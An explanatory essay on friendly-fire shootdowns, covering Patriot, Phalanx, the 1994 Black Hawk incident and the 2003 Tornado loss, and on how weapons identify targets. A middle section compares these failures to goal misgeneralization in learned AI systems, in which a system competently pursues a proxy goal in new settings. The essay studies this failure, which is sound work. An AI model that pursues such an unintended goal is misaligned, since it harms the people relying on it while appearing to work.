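# What friendly-fire investigations show about target identification, and AI goals, failing in new settings

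## How weapons tell friend from enemy, and what it means for a learned goal to fail

Friendly fire is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. The Defense Science Board (1996), a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, put its historical share of deaths and injuries at 10 to 20 percent. Officers and engineers often call it "fratricide". The Pentagon's spokesman announced a third term, "incorrect targeting", on 6 December 2026, according to *Pentagon drops term 'friendly fire' in favor of 'incorrect targeting'* (Schroppe, 2026).

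An air-defence crew rarely sees what it shoots at. The radar detects objects far beyond eyesight, software classifies them, and the crew works from symbols on a screen. A weapon can therefore track an aircraft and guide a missile accurately, yet destroy an aircraft of its own side because the software misclassified it. AI safety researchers study a seemingly similar failure, in which an AI system performs well in training but competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. Official investigators have examined several shootdowns in detail. How useful these cases are as evidence about AI depends on what each weapon classified as a target, what had changed around it, and what the people in charge could see and do.

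### From detection to launch

Patriot is the US Army's mobile air and missile defence system. When successive reflections picked up by a Patriot battery's radar fit the path of one moving object, the computer opens a track, a running record of that object's position, height, speed and heading. A track is an inference, so interference can produce one when no object is there.

The computer then classifies the track by comparing its speed, height and flight path with stored criteria for aircraft, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions and so threaten the battery itself. The battery also sends a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. Patriot's classification depended partly on this exchange. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident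 to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response.

The track then gets an identity: friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The American doctrine *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017) treats this step as a logic tree and separates positive from procedural identification. Positive identification needs evidence such as an IFF reply, a visual sighting or a characteristic radar signature. Procedural identification relies on behaviour. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times counts as friendly. If an aircraft breaks these rules and nothing else identifies it, a crew may assume it is hostile. This is identification by elimination, in which the crew classes an aircraft as an enemy because no evidence marks it as a friend.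 Crews may also extend one aircraft's identity to others flying with it, which the Joint Chiefs describe as "guilt by association".

Even after identifying a target as an enemy, forces may fire only if the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when they may shoot, allow it. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American fighter pilot needed three things before firing at another aircraft: no IFF reply, a positive sign that it was hostile, and a report from an outside source such as a radar plane. The F-18 lacked the equipment to meet these requirements and had to stay out of the air-to-air fighting. The Defense Science Board counted no aircraft lost to friendly fire in that war, but it also noted that no serious threat from enemy aircraft developed, so the war did little to test the rules.

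Strict rules can also lead to deaths. The Board drew two curves, in which losses to friendly fire rise and losses to the enemy fall as the rules loosen. Total losses are lowest where loosening the rules slightly more would add as many deaths from friendly fire as it would prevent from enemy action. A commander who wants the fewest dead therefore accepts some friendly fire, and better identification lowers the amount. So a shootdown under investigation doesn't by itself prove that somebody set the rules badly.

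The decision and the launch come last. US doctrine separates the authority to assign an identity, to prepare an engagement and to fire, and different headquarters may hold each. A Patriot operator can still abort a missile in flight.

### What a missing reply means

IFF dates from the Second World War, when radar began to show aircraft at ranges where nobody could tell whose they were. Today's sets send the question on one radio frequency and the reply on another, and civil air traffic control uses the same pair. Among the several signal modes, Mode 1 is an old, unencrypted military code, so an enemy who learns it can imitate a friend. Mode 4, in service since the 1960s, encrypts the exchange, so both ends must hold the right keys.

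Mode 5 is the encrypted successor to Mode 4. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), lists its improvements. These include a random delay before each transponder replies, so that the answers of aircraft flying close together don't overlap, and a "lethal interrogation" just before firing, which a transponder answers even when its crew has left it in standby. In a joint test off the US East Coast in June 2013, neither Patriot nor Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system, could yet make full use of lethal interrogation. Aegis could not join at the start because the published instructions for switching on its Mode 5 equipment were wrong. By March 2024, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) had made Mode 5 the entry standard for a theatre of operations and called Mode 4 obsolete. Denmark and the Netherlands recorded in the same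 document that they had not finished introducing Mode 5.

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of anything. The Defense Science Board, with airliners and other neutral traffic in mind, described an object that does not reply as "not a friend, but not necessarily a hostile". Even "not a friend" is too confident, because friends can also fail to reply. A friendly transponder can fail without its crew noticing, as happened to the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The battery may lack the current codes, radio reflections can garble the exchange, or an aircraft's crew may have switched off the transponder to keep the enemy from exploiting its signals. How much a battery's crew can infer from silence depends on what share of the friends and neutrals nearby carry a working transponder, which the crew usually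 can't know.

NATO therefore tells its forces to always match interrogator data with at least one other source. It forbids them to use the lethal interrogation to help identify an object. Crews may use it only to stop an attack on a target they have already identified by other means.

### Who has to act before the weapon fires

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, describes Patriot's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode the weapon fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. If a distracted or puzzled crew does nothing, friendly aircraft are therefore safe in semi-automatic mode but in danger in automatic mode.

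The crew's job in automatic mode is supervisory control, which means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. The Army wanted this because a ballistic missile arrives too fast, and the calculations for hitting it are too complex, for people to work through each step by hand. But Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator could influence the logic of an engagement in progress.

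A weapon can have automatic identification without automatic firing, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse. Patriot and Aegis can both assign an identity to a track with no person involved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that this can reduce the crew's work and speed up identification when the sky is crowded, but warn that it can also lead to mistaken identity and friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or accidental protection of an enemy. A crew in semi-automatic mode may fire the weapon itself, but all it knows about the target is the symbol the computer chose.

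### A fixed category in a changed world

The intended category is the set of objects that the designers and users wanted the weapon to treat as targets, such as enemy missiles diving at the battery. The target category is the set that the weapon will actually treat as targets under its rules, which might be anything that comes down toward the radar within a certain range of speeds and angles and sends no reply. On a test range, the two categories may contain exactly the same objects. In Kuwait they differed. The RAF's board of inquiry into the Tornado loss found that criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world also fitted a jet descending to land.

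In most of the investigated cases, the weapon would have given the same track the same label a year earlier, but the traffic, the enemy, the equipment around the weapon or the job commanders gave it had since changed. Patriot's automatic mode began with a similar change of setting. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. There, almost anything falling was a target and mistakes were of little concern. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered air that friendly pilots also use. Hawley calls the logic "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

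In statistics, a distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was built or tested for and those in which people use it. There are three kinds, which are easiest to tell apart with notation. Let *x* be what the sensors report about an object and *y* its correct label, friend or enemy.

The inputs can change. When a battery tuned over flat desert moves to a coast with hills, ships and flocks of birds, the mix of sensor readings, P(*x*), changes, and the software receives readings that its designers never tested. The correct label for any given reading stays the same.

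The proportions of friendly and enemy objects can change instead. Suppose a rule flags every enemy missile and wrongly flags one friendly flight in a thousand. On the first day of a war, with 50 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, it raises about 51 alarms, one of them false. Two weeks later, the enemy has one missile left to fire and there are 5,000 friendly flights, so the rule raises about six alarms, five of them false. Each kind of object looks the same on radar as before; only P(*y*), the share of each kind in the sky, has changed. A crew that learned to trust the alarm in the first week would now mistake friendly flights for missiles in most cases when it sounds.

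In the last kind, the correct answer for the same input changes. Some radars can recognise an aircraft type from the way its engine blades modulate the echo. If only one side flies the F-16, an F-16's echo shows which side the aircraft is on. The Defense Science Board warned in 1996 that regional wars would put F-16s and Mirages on both sides, and then the same echo can come from a friend or an enemy. Small drones now pose the same problem, since the Joint Chiefs noted in 2017 that many friendly ones carry no IFF and are similar or identical to hostile ones. In both cases, P(*y* | *x*), the chance that an object with a given reading is an enemy, has changed.

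Each of these failures needs a different remedy. Wider testing helps when the inputs are new, and a stricter threshold or a second check helps when friends come to outnumber enemies. When both air forces fly the same aircraft, a sharper radar doesn't help, and the battery needs a different kind of information, such as position reports from its own side's planes.

### Written rules, learned categories and goals

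Engineers wrote the rules in most of the weapons that investigators have examined. They chose the speeds, heights and angles that define a missile, and a later inquiry can read those criteria and judge them too broad. Nobody writes down the criterion for a learned category. Developers label examples, and a training procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. If every enemy vehicle in the examples stood on sand, the model may have learned to detect sand, and the developers would have to test it on other ground, such as grass, to find out. Recognisers that compare a radar echo with a library of stored signatures fall between the two, because engineers choose the features but fill the library from data.

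Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) starts from the Tornado and argues that the lesson still applies to the new technology, because a fault that once lay in engineering can now lie in training data and weights. It is easy to accept that faults can lie there, but the claim that the lesson still applies needs more argument, since people introduce the two kinds of fault in different ways and look for them with different methods.

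Goal misgeneralization is a failure that only a learned system can have. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a case where a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal that produced good results in training but produces bad ones in new situations. The usual cause is a proxy, something that accompanied the intended goal throughout training but may not do so later. For example, if the coin in a video game always lies at the far end of the level during training, a program meant to get the coin may learn to reach the far end instead. This can happen even when the designers rewarded the right thing. The definition applies if the system's behaviour in the new setting amounts to doing some other task well, whether or not the system has an inner "desire" or any stored representation of a goal.

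A recognition error is different from a goal failure. A system that mistakes a friendly jet for a missile may be pursuing the right goal and simply fail to identify the object. The useful test is whether it could have done the intended task in the new setting. Shah and colleagues make that ability part of their definition, and they exclude systems that break down or act at random. An agent that can reach the coin but runs past it has a goal problem. If a classifier's inputs don't distinguish a jet from a missile, it has a recognition problem that a better goal would not fix. The distinction is hard to draw for systems that only attach labels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) concede this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and they study agents trained by reward because one can separate such an agent's understanding of how the environment works from what it seeks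 there.

By this definition, a Patriot that follows written criteria cannot misgeneralize a goal, because it never learned one. But when it guides a missile accurately to the wrong aircraft, the failure resembles goal misgeneralization. In both cases, most of the system works but is directed at the wrong target, which does far more damage than a weapon jamming.

### Which cases count

A shootdown is useful evidence only if someone with access to the records and the crew has established what happened, and an automated system had a part in identifying the target. That part may be large, as when a weapon in automatic mode classifies a track and fires, or small, as when people decide based on what a display shows. The loss of a US Navy F/A-18F to the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* in December 2024 meets the first condition because the Navy released its investigation in early December 2025, according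 to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 does not meet it yet. Only an initial assessment exists, and officials had not explained the error, identified the other aircraft or disclosed whether it fired, according to Frank's *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (2026).

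One famous accident fails the other test. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung out of line and fired a burst that killed nine soldiers and injured fifteen. Presenting the board of inquiry's findings, the defence minister said that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken, though people often cite the accident as a robot weapon turning on its own side. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, adds that inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type, and that a pin had failed in another country without the manufacturer telling South Africa. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that the minister told parliament days after the accident that the gun had come straight from repair.

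The board and the police both ruled out software and negligence. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, quotes one outside expert, Richard Young, who disputed the finding on negligence. Young believed the gun was missing the end-stops that should keep it from swinging beyond a set arc. That is a serious charge about safety on a firing range, but like the official explanation, it concerns the gun's mounting. In neither account did the gun mistake the soldiers for a target.

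## 1989 to 1996: automatic ship guns and the Black Hawk shootdown

Phalanx is an American 20 mm rotary cannon with its own search and tracking radars. Navies fit it to ships as a last defence against missiles. Unlike the gun at Lohatla, it can select its own targets. In automatic mode, it fires at any object it classifies as a threat unless the crew stops it.

Public descriptions of Phalanx give the criteria its computer uses to select targets, but not the exact numbers. An object qualifies if it is getting closer, its speed is between a minimum and a maximum, and its path could bring it into the ship. The gun doesn't use IFF, so a friendly aircraft can't protect itself by replying. The gun is meant to shoot missiles that are about to hit the ship, but it treats roughly anything that moves like one as a target. That is a reasonable trade-off when a missile is seconds away, because few friendly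 aircraft fly fast and straight at a warship.

### Decoy chaff and a towed target

On 25 February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri and other warships were shelling Iraqi-held Faylakah Island, off Kuwait. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles off the Missouri's port side. An Iraqi shore battery fired an anti-ship missile, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down, and the Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that gives a radar-guided missile a false target. Jarrett's Phalanx gun, in automatic mode, fired a burst at the chaff, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. Three bounced off and one went through thin metal and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

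The U.S. Department of Defense wrote that the gun "malfunctioned", but *TAB H*, another version of its account, uses the word "anomaly". If the gun malfunctioned, it fired at something that didn't meet its targeting criteria. If the chaff did meet them, the gun worked as designed and the criteria were too broad. A fault seems more likely, because a chaff cloud drifts with the wind and should fail any test for minimum speed. But neither version identifies a faulty part, and both come from an inquiry into exposure to depleted uranium, whose investigators needed to know where the rounds landed more than why the gun fired.

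Even the timing is in doubt, because The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst later that day, after Gloucester had left. According to this account, the crew of another British destroyer saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up, mistook it for a missile launch and warned the other ships. In either account, the gun could have fired without anyone aboard Jarrett making a mistake at that moment, because the crew had already put it in automatic mode and would have had very little time to stop a quick burst.

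In the second accident, a person gave the order to fire. On 4 June 1996, during a naval exercise 1,600 miles west of Hawaii, a US Navy A-6E attack jet was towing a radar-reflecting practice target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri. Newdick (2021) explains in *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* that the ship's crew was supposed to identify the jet before engaging the target. Instead, the ship's Phalanx gun shot down the jet. Both aviators ejected, and the Yugiri rescued them.

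A Japanese navy official at first suspected a mechanical problem, and the two countries halted live firing, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). The investigation by Japan's Defense Agency instead blamed the gunnery officer for ordering fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position, and the captain for failing to catch the mistake, according to the newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

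Those errors explain why the gun fired too early, but not why it hit the jet instead of the target. That mistake is unsurprising, because the gun's computer judges by motion, and a jet and the object it tows fly the same course at the same speed. Little distinguishes them except the gap between them. In The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996), a Defense Ministry official said the cable was 100 yards long, compared with a usual distance of as much as three miles. Other accounts dispute the length. If the official was right, a jet at 400 knots would have been less than half a second ahead of its target. The exercise was safe only while people kept track of which object was which. Later versions of Phalanx have cameras that point along the barrel, which Newdick describes as a way to check by eye whether a target is a friend.

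### Two helicopters in the no-fly zone

Checking a target by eye can also fail. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by eye over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard, including American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. The pilots chose the target themselves, but much of their information came, or should have come, from IFF sets and the displays of a radar plane.

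An Air Force accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses in six weeks. Congress later had its audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), review the investigation. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) draws on more than 160 further interviews, but the Pentagon refused to let GAO question the officers who had decided on charges.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from the part of Iraq north of the 36th parallel, to protect the Kurds. Each day, fighters swept this zone by radar first. The orders said no other allied aircraft should enter before them, so any aircraft they found there was probably not friendly.

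Commanders had made an official exception to that pattern for the Army's Black Hawks, because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, nobody told the fighter pilots. The daily flight schedule gave the helicopters' times only as "as required". An aircraft already in the zone at the start of the day might now well be American, but the F-15 pilots still had good reason to assume it wasn't. In statistical terms, the correct label for the same input had changed.

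### The replies the pilots did and did not get

In Mode 1, the old unencrypted IFF mode, allied aircraft were also supposed to send code 42 outside the zone and 52 inside it. The Black Hawks kept sending 42 after they entered. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

The lead F-15 pilot found a slow, low contact on his radar and queried it unsuccessfully in Mode 1. He then tried Mode 4, the encrypted mode. His display showed a friend for about a second, but not for the remaining four or five seconds of the query. His later Mode 4 attempts failed, and so did his wingman's only Mode 4 attempt. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot described the first Mode 4 response simply as positive. Nine days later he told the board that it had lasted only a second and attributed it to an "anomaly" in the equipment. He may have been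 right, but the pilots gave more weight to the missing replies than to the encrypted reply, which was stronger evidence.

They also skipped a better check, Mode 2, which carries a code specific to each aircraft. The standing orders named Modes 2 and 4 as the main ways to identify friends in the zone, and the helicopters were sending the right Mode 2 codes. But before takeoff, the lead pilot had briefed his flight to use Modes 1 and 4.

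No one has yet explained why the fighters received so little. The board's president, a major general, blamed the missing Mode 1 reply on the wrong code. GAO relied on a later Air Force analysis to conclude that he was mistaken. With the settings the lead pilot said he used on some attempts, his F-15 should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. The radar plane's recording shows that the plane was receiving replies in both modes while the fighters reported none.

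Investigators found only possible explanations for the failure of Mode 4, the encrypted IFF mode. GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident* (1997), the printed edition of the same review, reproduces the board president's opinion, which lists five. The pilots may have selected the wrong mode, or their sets may have processed the signals wrongly. The helicopter crews may have loaded the wrong codes, the two helicopters' replies may have garbled each other, or mountains may have blocked the signal. The commander of the US Army in Europe objected to the suggestion about the helicopter crews because nothing in the board's evidence supported it. Tests didn't settle the matter. The lead fighter's set worked. The wingman's couldn't display Mode 4 signals from a test set, but laboratories that took it apart found no fault. One helicopter's transponder was destroyed. The other had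 been switched on but was too damaged for anyone to tell whether it had fully worked. Missing IFF codes played a part in friendly fire in 2003, but nobody could establish whether a code problem caused the Mode 4 failure in 1994.

### What the radar-plane crew knew

An AWACS, a large radar plane with a crew of controllers, was circling over Turkey to direct the day's flights. The Black Hawk pilots had checked in with its crew when they entered the zone, and they called again when they left Zakhu for Irbil, a town much deeper inside it. When the helicopters flew in among mountains, their radar and IFF returns faded. Leveson and colleagues describe how the computer kept moving their track across the screen at its last known speed and direction, but the letter H marking it as a helicopter disappeared.

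The lead F-15 pilot reported his contact to the AWACS crew, who replied that they had nothing at that spot. He reported again, and this time a controller confirmed a radar return there, without adding that it might be friendly. Meanwhile, the helicopters' IFF replies appeared intermittently from about seven minutes before the shootdown, grew more frequent over the next three minutes, and then were continuous for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to separate them. The board's president found that four officers had access to this information, but he saw no evidence that any of them had noticed or acted on it.

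He gave several reasons. The officer in charge of the mission crew had flown only once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. The controllers weren't clear about who was responsible for the helicopters and didn't see helicopter flights as an integral part of the operation. The Black Hawk crews couldn't talk to the fighters, because they were on a different frequency and the fighters used anti-jamming radios that the Army helicopters lacked. Leveson and colleagues note that six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. They got new radios only after the shootdown.

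The AWACS also carried an officer with the authority to stop an attack. Pilots were under orders to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to him, but the F-15 pilots did not. He heard their exchange with the controllers anyway. He told the board that he was thinking about a possible Iraqi trap and had no idea that the pilots would act so fast. GAO learned of an earlier incident that the accident board never heard about. About a week before the shootdown, another officer in the same post had told F-15 pilots to break off from an Iraqi aircraft, and they had at first ignored him. The director of operations then told the F-15 unit's representative that this officer's word was final.

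### Recognition as a learned category

The electronic checks had given no clear answer, so the pilots flew down to look. Each made a single pass. The lead pilot was worried about ground fire and about hitting the ground, so he stayed high for as long as he could and saw the helicopters for three or four seconds. The wingman was farther away and saw them for two or three. The lead pilot took them for Hinds, Soviet-built attack helicopters that Iraq flew, and asked the wingman to confirm. "Tally two," the wingman replied. The lead pilot took this as agreement, and each pilot fired one missile. The wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters.

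Fighter pilots learn to recognize a Hind from pictures, not from a written rule, so what they take to be a Hind depends on which pictures they have seen. According to Leveson and colleagues, Air Force pilots like these two got very little practice with Army helicopters, which fly much lower than fighters and seldom cross their path. They add that the Army had supplied the helicopter photographs, and that soldiers had taken all of them from the ground. None of the Black Hawk pictures showed the extra fuel tanks that the helicopters could carry on short wings.

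On 14 April, the Black Hawks were carrying those tanks, and the pilots saw them from above. A Hind carries weapons on short wings, so for someone who had studied only these pictures, a load hanging from the wings would have been a good sign of a Hind. It was no longer reliable once a Black Hawk carried a load there too. The board's president found that the pilots had not recognised the difference between fuel tanks and weapons, and that neither had received recent, adequate recognition training. Machines that learn to recognise targets from images can have the same kind of gap in their training.

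It is harder to say how much the training explains. Nobody tested the two pilots on pictures of Black Hawks with tanks, seen from above, so the account of what they had learned is inferred from what they had been shown. The president also concluded that the pilots were unlikely to make out the helicopters' markings at the speeds, heights and distances of the two passes. Better pictures might have taught them the shape of a Black Hawk with tanks, but would not have helped them make out a small flag.

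The pilots' expectations also contributed to the mistake. Almost everyone had told them, wrongly, that there were no friendly helicopters in the zone. Suppose that what the lead pilot saw in his three-second look fitted a Black Hawk twice as well as it fitted a Hind. If he already believed that only one helicopter in a hundred there was American, the odds would still favour a Hind by about 50 to 1, so the look would not have changed his mind.

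Even if the helicopters had been Hinds, that would not have proved they were enemy aircraft. The lead pilot told GAO that he saw no Iraqi flag or hostile behaviour. Having mistaken the Black Hawks for Hinds, he decided whose they were by elimination. He assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, though he accepted that they could have been Syrian or Iranian.

### Who was to blame

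The board's president described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters and ended with the lead pilot's wrong identification and the wingman's failure to say that he hadn't identified the helicopters. In September 1994, a separate Air Force task force found a narrower set of failures, with breakdowns by the AWACS crew and the fighter pilots but no larger problem in the service. An official from the Air Force's combat command counted more than 130 mistakes.

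Scott Snook, an Army officer who wrote a book-length study of the shootdown, was more interested in how so many people could behave normally and still produce it. He describes "practical drift", in which each unit slowly moves away from the written procedures towards habits that suit its own work, and nobody notices the mismatch until the units depend on each other. The Black Hawks' use of code 42 inside the zone fits this well, because it had caused no trouble while nobody relied on it.

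The officers who ran the operation were harsher on the pilots. The task force's commander told GAO that F-15 pilots were competing with F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only fighter kill and every fighter kill over Bosnia. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. A call to headquarters would have slowed things down and, in his view, made the F-15 pilots miss their chance. The officer who directed the mission that day pointed out that the helicopters were so slow that the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught them.

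If this is right, the pilots not only failed to recognise a Black Hawk but also chose not to find out more when they could have. The wingman partly conceded this when he told GAO, "We should have taken another pass". But there is better evidence that the pilots had no need to hurry than that rivalry made them do so. The claim about rivalry is a commander's opinion about other people's motives, and he had himself received a letter of admonition and lost his post over the shootdown.

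There was also a dispute about whether the pilots had broken the rules of engagement. The board's president wrote that the lead pilot had acted within them. Leveson and colleagues disagree, because the lead pilot neither reported the unknown aircraft to the command officer on the AWACS nor waited for approval to fire. *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement* concludes from the Air Force's position that if the pilots did follow the rules, the rules may have been seriously deficient.

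The Air Force investigated 14 officers and convicted none. The officer who examined the AWACS crew's conduct advised against homicide charges because the pilots' mistake was an independent act that the crew could not have foreseen. The pilots' wing commander, who led the inquiry into their conduct, charged the wingman with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty. A military judge recommended dropping the case because the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered him, which would have relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters. The lead pilot testified under a grant of immunity and received a letter of reprimand. Only the AWACS's senior director faced a court-martial, which acquitted him. In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing where victims' families spoke, the Air Force's chief of staff barred both pilots from flying duties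 for three years and three AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

### The changes ordered

Commanders began changing procedures within a day. They tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters and put the Black Hawks' flight times on the daily schedule. Every allied aircraft had to get spoken confirmation that its Mode 4 was working before it entered the zone. The Black Hawks received radios that could reach the fighters. By mid-October 1994 the Air Force had retested all its AWACS crews, and by August 1996 it had increased the number of crews from 28 to 40.

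Two of the changes dealt with recognition. Ground crews painted white stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades so that a pilot looking down would see a mark no Hind carried. The Air Force also replaced its training slides and video, first with computer-based lessons and then, in January 1996, with a program that let crews view aircraft in three dimensions or in motion, from many angles, against different backgrounds, and in every configuration and paint scheme. The stripes made friendly helicopters easier to distinguish from Hinds, regardless of a pilot's training. The new program gave crews more examples to learn from, but it could cover only the fittings and colours that somebody had thought to include.

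## 2003: Patriot batteries shoot down a Tornado and a Hornet

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets because their screens showed the jets as enemy missiles. Unlike the F-15 pilots in 1994, who flew down to look at the helicopters they shot, the Patriot crews never saw their targets. On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both men aboard. On 2 April, a battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units engaged eleven targets in that war, so the two jets were 18 percent of the total.

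### How the Army came to trust the automatic mode

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a nuclear missile defence whose computer would run most of the battle once a person gave it permission to start. According to Hawley, Patriot got the mode because it was available and because a mostly automatic defence might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Some people in the Army wanted it to be the normal way to fight, but studies of Patriot that Hawley worked on at the time suggested that the logic was too brittle to use against ordinary aircraft. The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 with guidance that units should not use automatic mode.

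The Army changed its mind about automatic mode because of ballistic missiles. Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot didn't shoot any down. After the war, the Army was delighted with the weapon and began to rely on automatic mode.

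The Army learned to trust automatic mode in a war where Patriot may have missed most of its targets. President George H. W. Bush told employees of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that it had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. A congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that the true figure was no more than four out of 47, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about the problems people have with automated air defence. He argued for caution with the people who developed Patriot and its training, but didn't persuade them. The Army later staffed Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and trained them less. Meanwhile, a series of operational tests showed that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley, software upgrades didn't fully fix the problem, and information about it didn't reach training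 or battle procedures, so crews could go on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

Hawley has an interest in this story, since the shootdowns proved him right, but a briefing on friendly fire from the Army's own lessons-learned centre supports him. The centre produced it while the investigations were still open, and Government Executive described it in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. The centre noted that past exercises in the region had positively identified too few aircraft. It also found that Patriot's control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the sky.

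Some soldiers in Kuwait had already seen the system go wrong. In February 2003, a Texas television reporter and his crew joined a Patriot battalion there. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, describes soldiers watching what looked like an incoming missile when a Raytheon employee threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often, the screens showed missiles where there was nothing. Raytheon's trainer couldn't get the system to reproduce these false tracks, so crews couldn't practise on them. Riggs also quotes an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had false missile tracks before the invasion, and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

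Patriot's job in this war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed its performance for the Pentagon. It had no orders to defend against aircraft. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* quotes Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had criticised Patriot's record in 1991, as saying that with the Iraqi air force grounded there was no reason ever to fire at an airplane. That is true, but a ban on firing at aircraft would not have saved either jet, because the crews thought they were firing at missiles.

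### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names its crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, when it was still 22 March in Britain, Main had just begun his descent. The jet was at 17,938 feet when the missile hit.

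The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The track met every criterion for such a missile, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they fired. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew launched the Patriot missile themselves. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes Patriot as fully automatic, with operators monitoring it, when used against ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars. Against the Tornado, it seems the identification was automatic but the crew decided to fire.

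The RAF's board of inquiry had the jet's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. It named eight contributory factors:

1. The criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The board thought that they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have.
2. The rules of engagement could not reliably stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile.
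3. Doctrine and training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but the training had covered generic threats more than Iraqi ones or false alarms.
4. The battery was operating "autonomously", which here means apart from its headquarters, not without people. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery.
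5. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft were using.
6. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
7. The people who planned the route home had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries and the likely arcs of their missiles.
8. The instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading.

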